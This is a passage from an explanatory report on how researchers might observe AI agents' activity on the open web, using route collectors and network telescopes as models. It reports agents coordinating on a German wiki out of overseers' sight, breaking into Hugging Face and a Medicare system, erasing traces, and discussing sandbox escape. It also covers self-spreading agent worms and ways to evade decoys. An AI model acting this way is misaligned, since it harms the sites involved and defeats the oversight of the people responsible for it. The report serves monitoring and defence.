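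Updates surged in all three outbreaks, but delays rose noticeably only during Slammer. Nimda's surge was similar in size to Slammer's on this scale, but Roughan and colleagues did not remove session resets, so the collector itself probably caused part of Nimda's surge. The test machines were mostly in Europe and may have missed trouble elsewhere. Roughan and colleagues argue that a surge of updates can even mean routing is working, because routers are moving traffic away from damaged links.

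### Recognising a re-sent table

RIS records when a session closes and reopens, so researchers can tell when a re-sent table starts but not when it ends. In the years that Cheng and colleagues studied, RouteViews did not record these events. A simple remedy is to discard any 30 seconds of data with updates for more than 1,000 prefixes, but this would also discard real surges. Cheng and colleagues instead looked for short periods in which the updates covered nearly every prefix, as they do when a table is re-sent.

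For each update, their algorithm calculates how long it takes from that moment until the contributor has announced every prefix in its table. For example, a contributor with five prefixes might announce one change at each of seconds 10, 14 and 17, then re-send its table between seconds 21 and 25. Counting from second 10, the collector waits 15 seconds to receive all five prefixes. Counting from seconds 14, 17 and 21, it waits 11, 8 and 4 seconds. After that the wait becomes very long, because the first prefix in the re-sent table has already been sent. The shortest wait therefore marks the start of the transfer, and its length is the transfer's duration.

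Some routes disappear while a session is down, so the algorithm looks for 99% of the table. If two possible transfers overlap, it keeps the shorter one. In a test on three months of RIS data, with 1,664 resets among 166 contributors, the algorithm identified transfers with over 95% accuracy and found the exact start in 83% of those cases.

Removing a re-sent table from a count corrects the overcount but can't recover updates that the collector missed while the session was down. A researcher can find which routes changed by comparing the tables from before and after the gap, but can't tell how many times they changed.

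### The collector's own record

Sessions between collectors and the routers they monitor often fail. *Longitudinal Study of BGP Monitor Session Failures* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2010) examined eight years of data from six collectors. At the two collectors with multi-hop sessions, the median session reset three times a month. Half of the interruptions at the Oregon collector lasted six minutes or less, short enough to be mistaken for a quiet period, and a tenth lasted 48 minutes or more.

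Between 14% and 37% of the resets, depending on the collector, came from the collector's own restarts or local network faults. Cheng and colleagues identified these by looking for moments when at least 90% of a collector's contributors reset together. They checked the results for Amsterdam against the collector's log and found that the log was missing five restarts that were evident in the routing data.

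In October 2002 RIPE NCC turned off the keepalive timers on its collectors, because some had stopped sending messages while saving their tables and so triggered waves of resets. In Amsterdam the median number of resets fell to about a quarter of its previous level, but the collectors could no longer tell a broken connection from a contributor with nothing to report. RIPE NCC restored the timers in November 2006. Slammer struck while most RIS sessions had no timers, so the RIS record of it probably has fewer re-sent tables but more unmarked gaps. Aldridge and Vural (2003) presented that record three days later in *A first look at Saturday's MS-SQL worm*. They plotted changes in the state of the collectors' sessions alongside the announcements and withdrawals so that their audience could compare them.

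Instruments are especially likely to fail during the events they are meant to record. Code Red's traffic led a campus to install a filter that cut off the San Diego telescope's monitor, and Witty's traffic filled the telescope's connection. A detector therefore needs a continuous record of its own condition, including which feeds are working, when feeds stopped, how many messages it dropped and when its operators changed its settings. Without that record, a broken feed can look like a quiet network, and the detector's own restart can look like a worldwide event.

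A record of which feeds are down affects alarms as well as later research. Suppose a hijack detector has 400 feeds and raises an alarm when 70% of them carry a suspicious route. If 100 feeds are down and 240 of the rest carry the route, dividing by 400 gives 60% and no alarm, while dividing by the 300 working feeds gives 80% and triggers one.

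## What outsiders have seen of AI agents' activity

There is no equivalent of RouteViews or the San Diego telescope for AI agents. In 2026, people outside the AI companies learned about agents' activity mostly from text agents had left on public websites. They could also read posts on a social network built for agents, and a few companies that sell bot protection published summary traffic figures.

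### The message board on a German wiki

In late August 2026, four researchers found that AI agents had been using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on tasks that involved looking up facts on the web, and used the posts to share answers and coordinate. The tasks seem to have had a time limit, so answers that other agents had already posted were valuable.

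The dates below come mainly from a summary by the programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on the practice page of another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts cleaning them up |
| 16 June | Start of a week in which agents make about 13,000 edits |
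| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1 to 2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| Late August | The researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |

Public detection therefore came 103 days after the first post on DseWiki, although anyone could have read the posts during that time. The moderator noticed them after nine days but seems to have treated them as ordinary spam. The agents had left almost two months before the researchers found the site.

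The researchers had started looking after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, to list the kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, then used a script to investigate each kind, including old wikis. Because they relied on good guesses rather than a sample of the web, the search has no observed fraction, and nobody can scale the 18,000 posts up to a total.

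Several pieces of evidence link the agents to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). The edits came faster than people could make them, and the questions resembled those that AI companies use to train and test models. The users called themselves and one another agents, and about half chose names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". According to server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

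Most pieces of this evidence are weak on their own. The agents made 13,000 edits a week, more than one a minute, day and night, which suggests automation but doesn't identify a company. Anyone can sign a post with OpenAI's name, and Microsoft rents its cloud to many customers. The employee visits are better evidence because they are harder to fake. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, so the attribution doesn't depend only on the traces.

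Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the posts carried 3,700 distinct self-given names, or about five posts per name. One agent could use several names, and several agents could independently pick an obvious name such as "OpenAIResearcher". Telescope operators have the same difficulty counting infected machines when networks reassign or share the machines' addresses.

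It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents that happened to use it, so that later agents had already learned to go there, but only OpenAI could check this.

### The search for more sites

Within hours of the report's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the agents' odd names and reused phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites within about a week, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Von Arx and her co-authors added ten sites to their own report. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that six investigations together had found more than ten previously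 undisclosed sites. These lists probably overlap, so their totals can't be added.

Nolan (2026) describes some of the finds in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*. Between May and July, agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. On text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics for Iowa. Vanderbilt University's public web statistics included tens of thousands of requests to a single campus news address, and these contained agents' queries about crime data. This evidence survived because the university happened to publish its server statistics.

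Most of the other finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence has no independent confirmation. Volunteers can read what an agent wrote but can't tell who was running it, so they haven't traced most of the sites to any company. If two posts share a phrase, the same company may have run both agents, or two companies may have given their agents similar tasks. Since 4 September, somebody could also have copied the published phrases as a joke. Posts reliably dated before then are safer evidence, because hardly anyone outside the company knew at the time which phrases to imitate.

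A search for known names and phrases also misses agents that post under ordinary names or write in a different style. Fourteen sites is therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate how much higher the true number is.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent samples, and the same method can estimate the number of sites. Suppose one team finds 20 sites, another finds ten, and five are on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's sites, so it has probably found about half of all sites, which makes the total about 40. This works only if the searches are independent. Volunteers who start from the same published phrases will tend to find the same sites, which makes the estimate too low.

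### Records kept by other services

Some of the best evidence came from services that keep public records for other purposes, such as urlquery.net, which people normally use to scan websites for malicious software. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), a team led from the research organisation Transluce, found about 30,000 scans there that may have come from agents. The scans date from November 2025 to September 2026. The team considers agent activity well supported only from 6 March 2026, at least two months before any previously known incident. It links some of the scans, but not all, to the agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

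The Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt also keeps a record of the pages that users ask it to save. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 requests in that record for a US Department of Education site, apparently all from 17 June. More than 10,000 included a tag beginning with "oai". Of the tagged requests, 99.6% used a combination of search settings that matched one question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who reported racial harassment.

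The match is strong evidence of what the agents were doing but weaker evidence of who ran them, because any company can use a public test. The link to OpenAI therefore depends more on the tag and on similar activity elsewhere. Only about one request in 20 carried the tag, so anyone who counted only tagged requests would have missed most of the traffic.

The same archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, on 28 May and 9 June, for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The methods resembled those of the agents the team had attributed to OpenAI, but the requests lacked comparable identifying evidence, and the team did not confidently attribute them to the company.

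Agents' descriptions of themselves can also mislead observers. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, used urlquery.net's records to study agents that were answering questions about places in China. The volunteers traced the agents' code to Tencent's cloud and found that the setup was consistent with that of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model. The agents' calendars suggested an East Asian time zone. Yet some of the agents called themselves Claude, which is Anthropic's model, and the volunteers think they were probably mistaken.

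The volunteers also sent questions to the agents, which could give them evidence that no stored record contains. But a question may change what an agent does next, just as a telescope's reply to incoming traffic may change what the sender does next.

Outsiders found the Chinese agents much sooner than the earlier ones:

| Activity | First known date | Researchers' report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
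| Scans on urlquery.net | 6 March | 23 September | 201 days |
| Posts on DseWiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days |
| Requests to Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | 30 September | 125 days |
| Requests to the US Department of Education | 17 June | 30 September | 105 days |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | 28 September | 14 October | 16 days |

The delay probably shortened because volunteers knew by late September which records to check. It would presumably be long again if agents used a service nobody was watching.

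Even a careful search can fail to identify the operator. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public list of such finds, includes a volunteer's 14 October post about searches of five historical newspaper archives. The post is marked "Model and operator unknown". Another post from the same day names models from several developers, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5 and Grok 4.5, in runs of public tests. A developer's model may be running on someone else's account, so identifying the model does not identify the person responsible.

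The widest search came from Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports its conclusion that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the FBI, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public. Asymmetric Security could not tell whether the agents had also reached sensitive data, because it relied only on public records and found signs that the agents had erased some traces of their activity.

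No outside expert had confirmed these findings when Smalley wrote, and the company had given little detail on how it reached them. It also sells investigations of this kind, so it benefits from the publicity. But erased records are a problem for every search of this type. A worm can't delete its packets from a telescope's disk, because the telescope's operator holds the only copy. Agents' posts sit on other people's websites, where the agents, a moderator or the site's owner may be able to remove them before any researcher sees them.

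### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not been allowed to read. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI denied a separate claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after the report came out, but did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the posts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). It called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

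The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. EU law gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and less time for the gravest ones. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

OpenAI later said that its review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. This does not rule out smaller incidents, including most of those the volunteers found. OpenAI responded to Asymmetric's findings by saying that it was investigating and that much of the activity was routine research using public information.

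Public traces also can't replace disclosure when agents reach private systems. OpenAI learned in mid-August that its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare programme and reached non-public information. According to Smalley, it did not publicise this until the country's prime minister had told reporters.

Companies can invite outsiders to inspect their internal records, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. It brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They could examine evidence that volunteers couldn't reach, but it covered only roughly the week of the attack, and they had only a few days at OpenAI's offices to examine it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have a reason to stay on good terms with the company because they depend on it for future access. The volunteers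 don't need anyone's permission, but they can see only what the agents left in public.

### Moltbook and the problem of counting agents

Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January 2026, seems at first to avoid these problems, because agents are meant to post there and anyone can read what they write. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes it as a Reddit-style discussion site. Matt Schlicht, head of the company Octane AI, started it. Most of the early agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to a user's computer.

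Within days the site claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. They belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. One person with a short program can register thousands of agents, so the 1.5 million figure mostly reflects how easy it was to sign up.

Early in February the site had about 200,000 posts. Even if each post came from a different account, at least 1.3 million of the 1.5 million accounts had never posted. Some of these may have commented or only read, but many were probably idle.

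The true number of active agents could even be below 17,000, the lowest of these figures. People could write posts themselves and publish them under an agent's name, so some of the accounts may have had no working agent at all. The highest figure is almost 90 times the lowest.

Early posts included tips for carrying out users' requests, a proclamation of a new religion, and calls to exterminate humanity. A reader can't tell whether an agent wrote such a post unprompted, an agent wrote it at its owner's request, or the owner typed it. OpenClaw also works with any company's model, so the posts are poor evidence of how a particular model behaves.

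Moltbook's record also has a selection bias, like that of route collectors, whose contributors are volunteers. It covers agents whose owners chose to send them there, and these are unlikely to resemble agents that book travel or write software.

### Commercial counts of agent traffic

Companies that deliver or protect websites can observe far more traffic than any volunteer. Human Security, which sells protection against bots, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025 for a report published in 2026. Its main result, according to the news summary *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, was that traffic generated by AI systems or on their behalf nearly tripled in a year.

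Most of that traffic did not come from agents. The total includes traffic from crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to train AI models, and scrapers, which fetch particular facts, such as prices, for immediate use. Traffic from agents and from browsers with built-in agents rose steeply but remained a tiny percentage of the total. A tripling of AI traffic is therefore weak evidence of how many agents there are. The number of requests per agent also varies, since one agent may make thousands for a single task while another needs only two to answer a question.

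More than 95% of the AI traffic went to retail, streaming and media, or travel sites. These industries have good reasons to pay for protection against bots, so the share probably reflects who the firm's customers are as well as where agents tend to go. Volunteer wikis and public archives are much less likely to be customers, so the firm could easily have missed everything that happened on DseWiki, even with a quadrillion records.

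Firms also have to decide which requests come from agents. A program that requests a web page normally sends a line of text naming itself, but it can put any name there. If an agent works through someone's ordinary browser, its requests come from that person's address and may look like the person's own. Requests an agent sends through an intermediary can appear to come from the intermediary. The Department of Education's server, for example, presumably recorded the June requests as coming from a Portuguese web archive.

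The opposite mistake is to count a person or a simple script as an AI agent. Agents make such a small share of all requests that even an accurate detector could be wrong about many of the requests it flags, as with hijack alerts.

Outsiders can't easily check for such errors. The firms publish summary figures but keep the underlying records, which contain information about their customers and those customers' visitors. They also have a reason not to reveal exactly how they recognise bots, since bot operators would read the explanation too. RouteViews users, by contrast, can download the stored messages and repeat an analysis.

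The firms also have a commercial interest in the results. Human Security gains customers when website owners worry about automated traffic, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and their business is how they get the data. But they choose the categories and the headline number, and nobody else can recalculate the figures.

Counts of the agents themselves are no better. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* covers a survey of 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browsers and office software. The researchers gave no exact figure for the number of agents in use across the web. The article also cites a McKinsey survey in which 62% of companies were at least experimenting with agents, which could mean anything from one employee's trial to thousands of agents running all day.

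## Whether telescopes and collectors could be built for AI agents

The volunteers who traced agents in 2026 had to guess which websites and archives to search, whereas packets and routes come to the operators of telescopes and collectors. Both instruments rely on features of the Internet, and traffic among AI agents has only some of those features.

| Feature | On the Internet | Among AI agents |
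|---|---|---|
| Known address space | IPv4 has exactly 2^32 addresses | Nobody has a full list of agents, and one person can register thousands |
| Random contact | Many worms and scanners try addresses at random | Agents mostly contact services that a directory, link or instruction names |
| Readable packets | A telescope operator can read the headers and any unencrypted content | A decoy's operator can read what the decoy receives, but encryption hides messages between other parties |
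| No need for consent | Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an empty address | An honest agent may contact an advertised decoy and give it a user's data |
| Common protocol | Networks all use BGP to exchange routes | Separate protocols cover tools, payments and messages |
| Neighbours that share state | Routers have to tell their neighbours which prefixes they can reach | Registries publish lists of tools and agents, but conversations stay between the parties |
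| Volunteers who gain | Contributors can use the data to check their own prefixes | Platforms could get early warnings, but would reveal information about their customers |

### Decoys in place of unused addresses

The nearest equivalent of a telescope would be a set of decoy endpoints. An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests, such as an agent's address for messages from other agents. The decoys would look like ordinary agents but do no work for anyone, so any message sent to them would be worth investigating.

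Suppose a platform hosts 40,000 real agents and researchers add 400 decoys. If agents pick their contacts at random from all 40,400, the observed fraction is p = 400/40,400, or about 0.0099. If an attacker compromises one agent and it messages six random peers an hour, the waiting-time formula gives an average of 1/(6 × 0.0099) ≈ 17 hours before it first reaches a decoy. The researchers would have to wait about 50 hours to be 95% sure of receiving a message. With a hundred compromised agents, the average wait falls to about 10 minutes.

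In an outbreak, the number of compromised agents grows while the researchers wait. Let r be the number of messages each compromised agent sends per hour, and s the share of messages that compromise their recipient. The outbreak then grows at a rate of about rs per hour at first. Adding up the messages, as in the worm calculation, shows that the decoys should have received

(p/s)(I − 1)

messages by the time the outbreak has reached I agents. The first message should therefore arrive when I is about 1 + s/p. The sending rate r cancels out because a higher rate speeds up the outbreak and its detection equally. If one message in ten succeeds, the decoys should receive their first message when about 11 agents are compromised, or 0.03% of the total. An operator who waits for five messages, to rule out mistakes, would raise the alarm at about 50.

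This assumes that agents stay compromised. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adapts epidemic models to agents and, more realistically, allows an affected session to return to normal, either by correcting itself or because someone resets it. The model also separates contact from adoption, since harmful behaviour spreads only if a usable path exists and the recipient then adopts it. Decoys can measure only attempts to spread the behaviour, because they don't act on what they receive. Their operator therefore can't estimate s, and a new outbreak would look much like harmless spam until the number of senders began to grow.

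### When agents don't choose at random

Agents rarely pick their contacts at random, and without random contact the estimate n/p can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the hundred compromised agents send 600 messages an hour between them. The number that reach the 400 decoys depends entirely on how the agents choose:

| How the agents choose their contacts | Messages reaching decoys per hour | Estimated total, n/p |
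|---|---|---|
| At random from all 40,400 | 6 | 600 |
| From agents they have dealt with before | 0 | 0 |
| From a directory that puts the most popular entries first | 0 | 0 |
| From a list of new arrivals, where one pick in ten is a decoy | 60 | 6,000 |
| From a text that tells them to contact one of the decoys | 600 | 60,000 |

The true total is 600 in every row, but the operator can see only the middle column. With Code Red II, researchers could read the worm's code and correct for its preference for nearby addresses. An agent's choice depends on its model, its instructions and what it has read recently, so there is no fixed rule to correct for.

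Data on agents' payments suggest how uneven their contacts can be. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of requesting it. The payments go through public blockchains, mostly one called Base. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one party has everything, was above 0.98 for payers, recipients and value.

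Even the size of the population is unclear. In June 2026 the main catalogue of x402 services had 25,163 entries that accepted payment on Base but only 811 distinct recipients, because two automated publishers had created 77% of the entries. Of those recipients, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. If researchers added 400 decoys, each with its own recipient, they would have 1.6% of the entries but a third of the recipients, and they could not infer their share of the traffic from either figure.

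Decoys could still work as an alarm and collect samples of harmful messages. Researchers could estimate totals from decoys only on a platform that pairs agents at random.

### A honeypot for AI servers

The closest working example is a honeypot that imitates the servers on which organisations run AI models. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe its design and first deployment in *InferD*. Of the 14 services it presents, nine look like software that people run themselves, including Ollama, a popular program for running models, and OpenClaw, the agent software behind most of Moltbook's early accounts. The other five look like commercial services that require a key, or like a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents use outside tools.

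InferD's decoys answer with prepared replies instead of running a model. InferD has 40 to 60 versions of the reply to a text-generation request, and it varies small details so that replies don't repeat exactly. It records the commands and tool calls it receives but never carries them out. The server's operating system blocks new outgoing connections, so an intruder could not use a faulty decoy to attack someone else.

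Hammouchi and Lenzini considered putting a real model behind the decoys, which would make longer conversations convincing. They rejected the idea because a model costs more to run, its answers are hard to reproduce, and the people they wanted to study could manipulate it.

InferD also has a way to recognise visitors that use AI. It accepts keys planted only to be stolen, and it puts a unique marker in some of its replies to anyone who uses one. If the marker appears in a later request, a model has probably processed the earlier reply and repeated part of it.

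The team ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. About 71% of the addresses sent a single request, and the remaining 680 or so sent an average of 33 each. Nearly two-thirds of the requests were only for the front page or the list of available models. Many sources belonged to known services that scan the whole Internet.

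The most significant find was 601 requests, sent from three addresses, that each contained a program for collecting cloud passwords and keys from any server that ran it. A longer version appeared three days later and could search more cloud services. One address was on a Tunisian mobile network and the other two were at a hosting company in Germany, but all three identified themselves with the same unusual text, which suggests a shared tool, though not necessarily one operator. The program would have returned the stolen keys in its reply to the request, so a monitor that looks for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

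InferD did not record any AI agents. Nobody used a planted key, no marker came back, and no visitor made a connected series of tool calls. If such visits arrive independently at a steady rate, recording none in eight weeks means the rate is probably below three per eight weeks for a server like this one. But that limit applies only to agents the decoy can fool. A capable agent could leave after asking a question with a checkable answer and finding that the server can't reason, or after noticing that replies arrive in milliseconds, while a real model takes seconds. The lack of stolen keys is even weaker evidence, because the team had not planted any where thieves would look.

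InferD is therefore a good detector of ordinary scanners looking for AI servers, because those scanners still choose their targets by address. Hammouchi and Lenzini suggest placing copies in many networks and combining their logs, as operators of distributed telescopes do, and cite the Holoscope platform of Sordello and colleagues as a model. With several sites, researchers could distinguish worldwide scanning from local campaigns and would have a better chance of recording rare visits by agents.

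### Programs that scan and text that spreads

An AI system could spread by copying itself between machines. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype that researchers built around a freely available AI model and ran in an isolated virtual network. Earlier worms followed fixed instructions, but this one can look for different weaknesses as it spreads.

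If a program like this tried random IPv4 addresses, today's telescopes would detect it. The San Diego telescope covers 0.254% of IPv4, so on average a single copy making one probe a minute would reach it after 6.6 hours, and the first probe from a thousand such copies would arrive in less than half a minute.

Recognising the probes as one worm would be harder, because copies could try different services and use a different attack on each. That would also weaken content filtering, the better of the two defences in the worm containment simulations. A program able to plan might avoid scanning by finding its targets in files on infected machines.

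Instructions can also pass between agents as text in an email, a shared document or a chat message. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed in a closed test that such text can spread from agent to agent by itself. Telescopes can't detect this, just as they can't detect a worm that spreads through chat contacts. They also couldn't detect the agents on the German wiki, because those agents made normal requests to a normal website.

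A decoy could receive such text if it belonged to the same chat group or mailing list as the affected agents. What it received would depend on which groups it had joined, which is not true of a telescope. It is also uncertain how much there is to detect. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that researchers have so far documented spread between agents mostly under controlled conditions.

### Counting who contacts whom

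The equivalent of a route collector would be a feed from places that agents' traffic already passes through, such as agent platforms, registries and gateways (the servers a company uses to handle its agents' requests). Their operators could report which agents had been in contact without sharing what the agents wrote.

Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, show what such a record might look like. They work at the US Air Force and MIT, and they store agents' messages in a traffic matrix, a table with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient. Each entry combines two counts in one complex number:

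A(i, j) = v + u√−1,

where v is the number of messages from agent i that reached agent j and u is the number that failed. An entry of 12 + 3√−1 means that the sender tried 15 times and succeeded 12 times. A second matrix counts every step of a message's route, in case other agents relayed it.

The team tested the idea in a simulation where a coordinating agent sends five explorers to map a grid of walls and open squares. In the simplest of four scenarios, the explorers communicate only with the coordinator. Every entry outside the first row and column should be zero, so a message between two explorers would stand out immediately.

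In another scenario, the coordinator directs agents 1 and 2, agent 1 directs agents 3 and 4, and agent 2 directs agent 5. Only 10 of the 30 possible pairs of sender and recipient should have any messages, so a message from agent 3 to agent 5 would be outside the chain of command. The other two scenarios limit how far apart agents can communicate. With the shorter limit, many messages fail, and the second part of each entry shows how many.

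The method requires no knowledge of how the agents work, but someone has to know which pairs should be in contact. In the simulation, the designers set those rules. None of the scenarios includes a misbehaving agent, so the simulation can't show how often an alarm would be right. The simulated network also recorded every message, whereas a real collector would receive only what its contributors sent. Tsoukatos and his co-authors leave the method's use in working systems to later research.

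The count of failures could be the most useful part, because an agent that guesses at addresses will often get no answer, as a scanning worm does. Many failures in one row would therefore suggest scanning. Text that spreads between agents already in contact would be much harder to find, because it would only add to counts already above zero.

An earlier project, *DBOS Network Sensing* (Lockton, Kepner and colleagues, 2025), tested how to combine records from many sites. Each site turns the sources and destinations of its web requests into a matrix and sends it to a central computer, which adds the matrices together. The total gives measures such as the largest number of destinations any one source contacted, a simple test for scanning. The team calculated that one central computer could keep up with about 1,750 sites, each receiving 10,000 requests a second.

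The test used randomly generated addresses, and the team postponed the step that would disguise real addresses. With the test's settings, a site sends a matrix after every 8.4 million requests. A site with 10,000 requests a second would report every 14 minutes, but one with 100 a second would report about once a day, so quieter sites would need to send a matrix after fewer requests.

Each row in a matrix of agents also needs a stable identity. Registries issue numbers to autonomous systems, but nobody does the same for agents across the open Internet. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that suitable technical standards exist for agents' credentials, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. They compare this with website encryption before Let's Encrypt, a free and automatic certificate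 authority, made certificates nearly universal. Until agents have a similar issuer, one person could give a single agent a hundred names, and it would appear as a hundred rows in the matrix.

### Records that are already public

Some agent activity already leaves a public record that resembles a collector's archive. Anyone can download the payments that Ling and colleagues studied, and no company has to agree to supply them. The record includes every payment made through the blockchain, so it has no sampling problem.

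The study counted 136.7 million payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. In 21% of payments, the payer and recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of wallets with other links, such as a shared source of funds. Each of these groups might belong to one operator or be a platform's internal accounts. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside the payer's group.

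The count was easy to inflate because the companies that relay the payments also cover the transaction fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. Ling and colleagues could only estimate that the independent payments were worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The blockchain records every payment, but it doesn't show who controls a wallet or whether an agent made the payment.

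*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets in which agents trade, like those that halt stock exchanges. A sudden rise in transactions between agents could trigger a breaker, which would first slow particular agents and, in the worst case, pause the whole market. On Base, the largest changes in volume came from operators starting and stopping their own campaigns, so a trigger based on the raw transaction count would have reacted mostly to those.

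Public lists of tools are another possible feed. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 MCP tools to find out what agents can do. The lists don't show which agents use a tool or for what, so the study also suggests tracking agents' actions on sites such as GitHub and scanning the web for active MCP servers. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Changes in these lists therefore partly reflect agents' own activity.

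A tool registry is probably the part of the agent world most like a routing table, because its entries have to be public for agents to find them. A detector could work much like a BGP hijack detector, keeping a baseline of who publishes each tool and flagging when a new publisher uses an existing name or a tool's description suddenly changes. Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers sign their releases so that agents can check where a tool came from. These signatures would serve a similar purpose to signed route records in BGP.

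A registry archive would not record a tool's replies, just as a route archive doesn't record traffic. An attacker who takes over the tool's server can put harmful instructions in those replies without changing the public entry, so the archive would not show the attack.

### Proposals for shared observation

Nobody seems to have published a full design for an agent observatory, including who would run it, what contributors would send and how to turn the data into estimates. Several proposals cover parts of the problem.

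Reid and colleagues describe the problem most directly, calling it a "population-scale monitoring gap". An organisation can monitor all its own agents and still not know that they are part of a harmful pattern involving other organisations' agents. Where organisations share a marketplace or platform with agreed rules, Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reports and shared monitoring that combines their data. Agents on the open Internet have no such shared platform, so there is no natural place to observe them and no obvious organisation to run the monitoring. Methods that rely on volunteers and partial data are at an early stage.

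*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason to start with incident reports. If one company's agent passes a harmful instruction to another company's agent, the first company can't observe the damage. Agents could file reports on incidents they come across, but someone would need to filter out the false and trivial ones, of which there could be many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for infrastructure that identifies agents and detects harmful behaviour, but leaves its form open.

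*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes using public information, as the volunteer investigators do, to search for AI systems that have escaped control. It would combine what the systems write, spending on computing and how people have set the systems up. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already studies what AI systems write. It collected over 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals. That is about 0.4%, but people are more likely to post strange conversations than ordinary ones, so the rate among all conversations could be far lower.

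Researchers could instead avoid the problem of an unknown population by choosing a group of agents in advance. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes following such a group over time, as the Nurses' Health Study followed nurses and helped to link smoking with heart disease. Researchers would record behaviour as it arose, so they could calculate how often a problem occurs per agent, which they can't do with decoys. But the results would apply only to agents like those in the group. The paper also warns that a link between a behaviour and a later outcome may have some other cause.

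In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, set up the CSAI Foundation, whose AI Risk Observatory is meant to monitor activity involving OpenClaw and MCP servers. The foundation also plans to run an environment where agents interact and to collect data from it. By November 2026 the foundation's home page listed the observatory as one of seven programmes but included no measurements from it.

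### Encryption, privacy and consent

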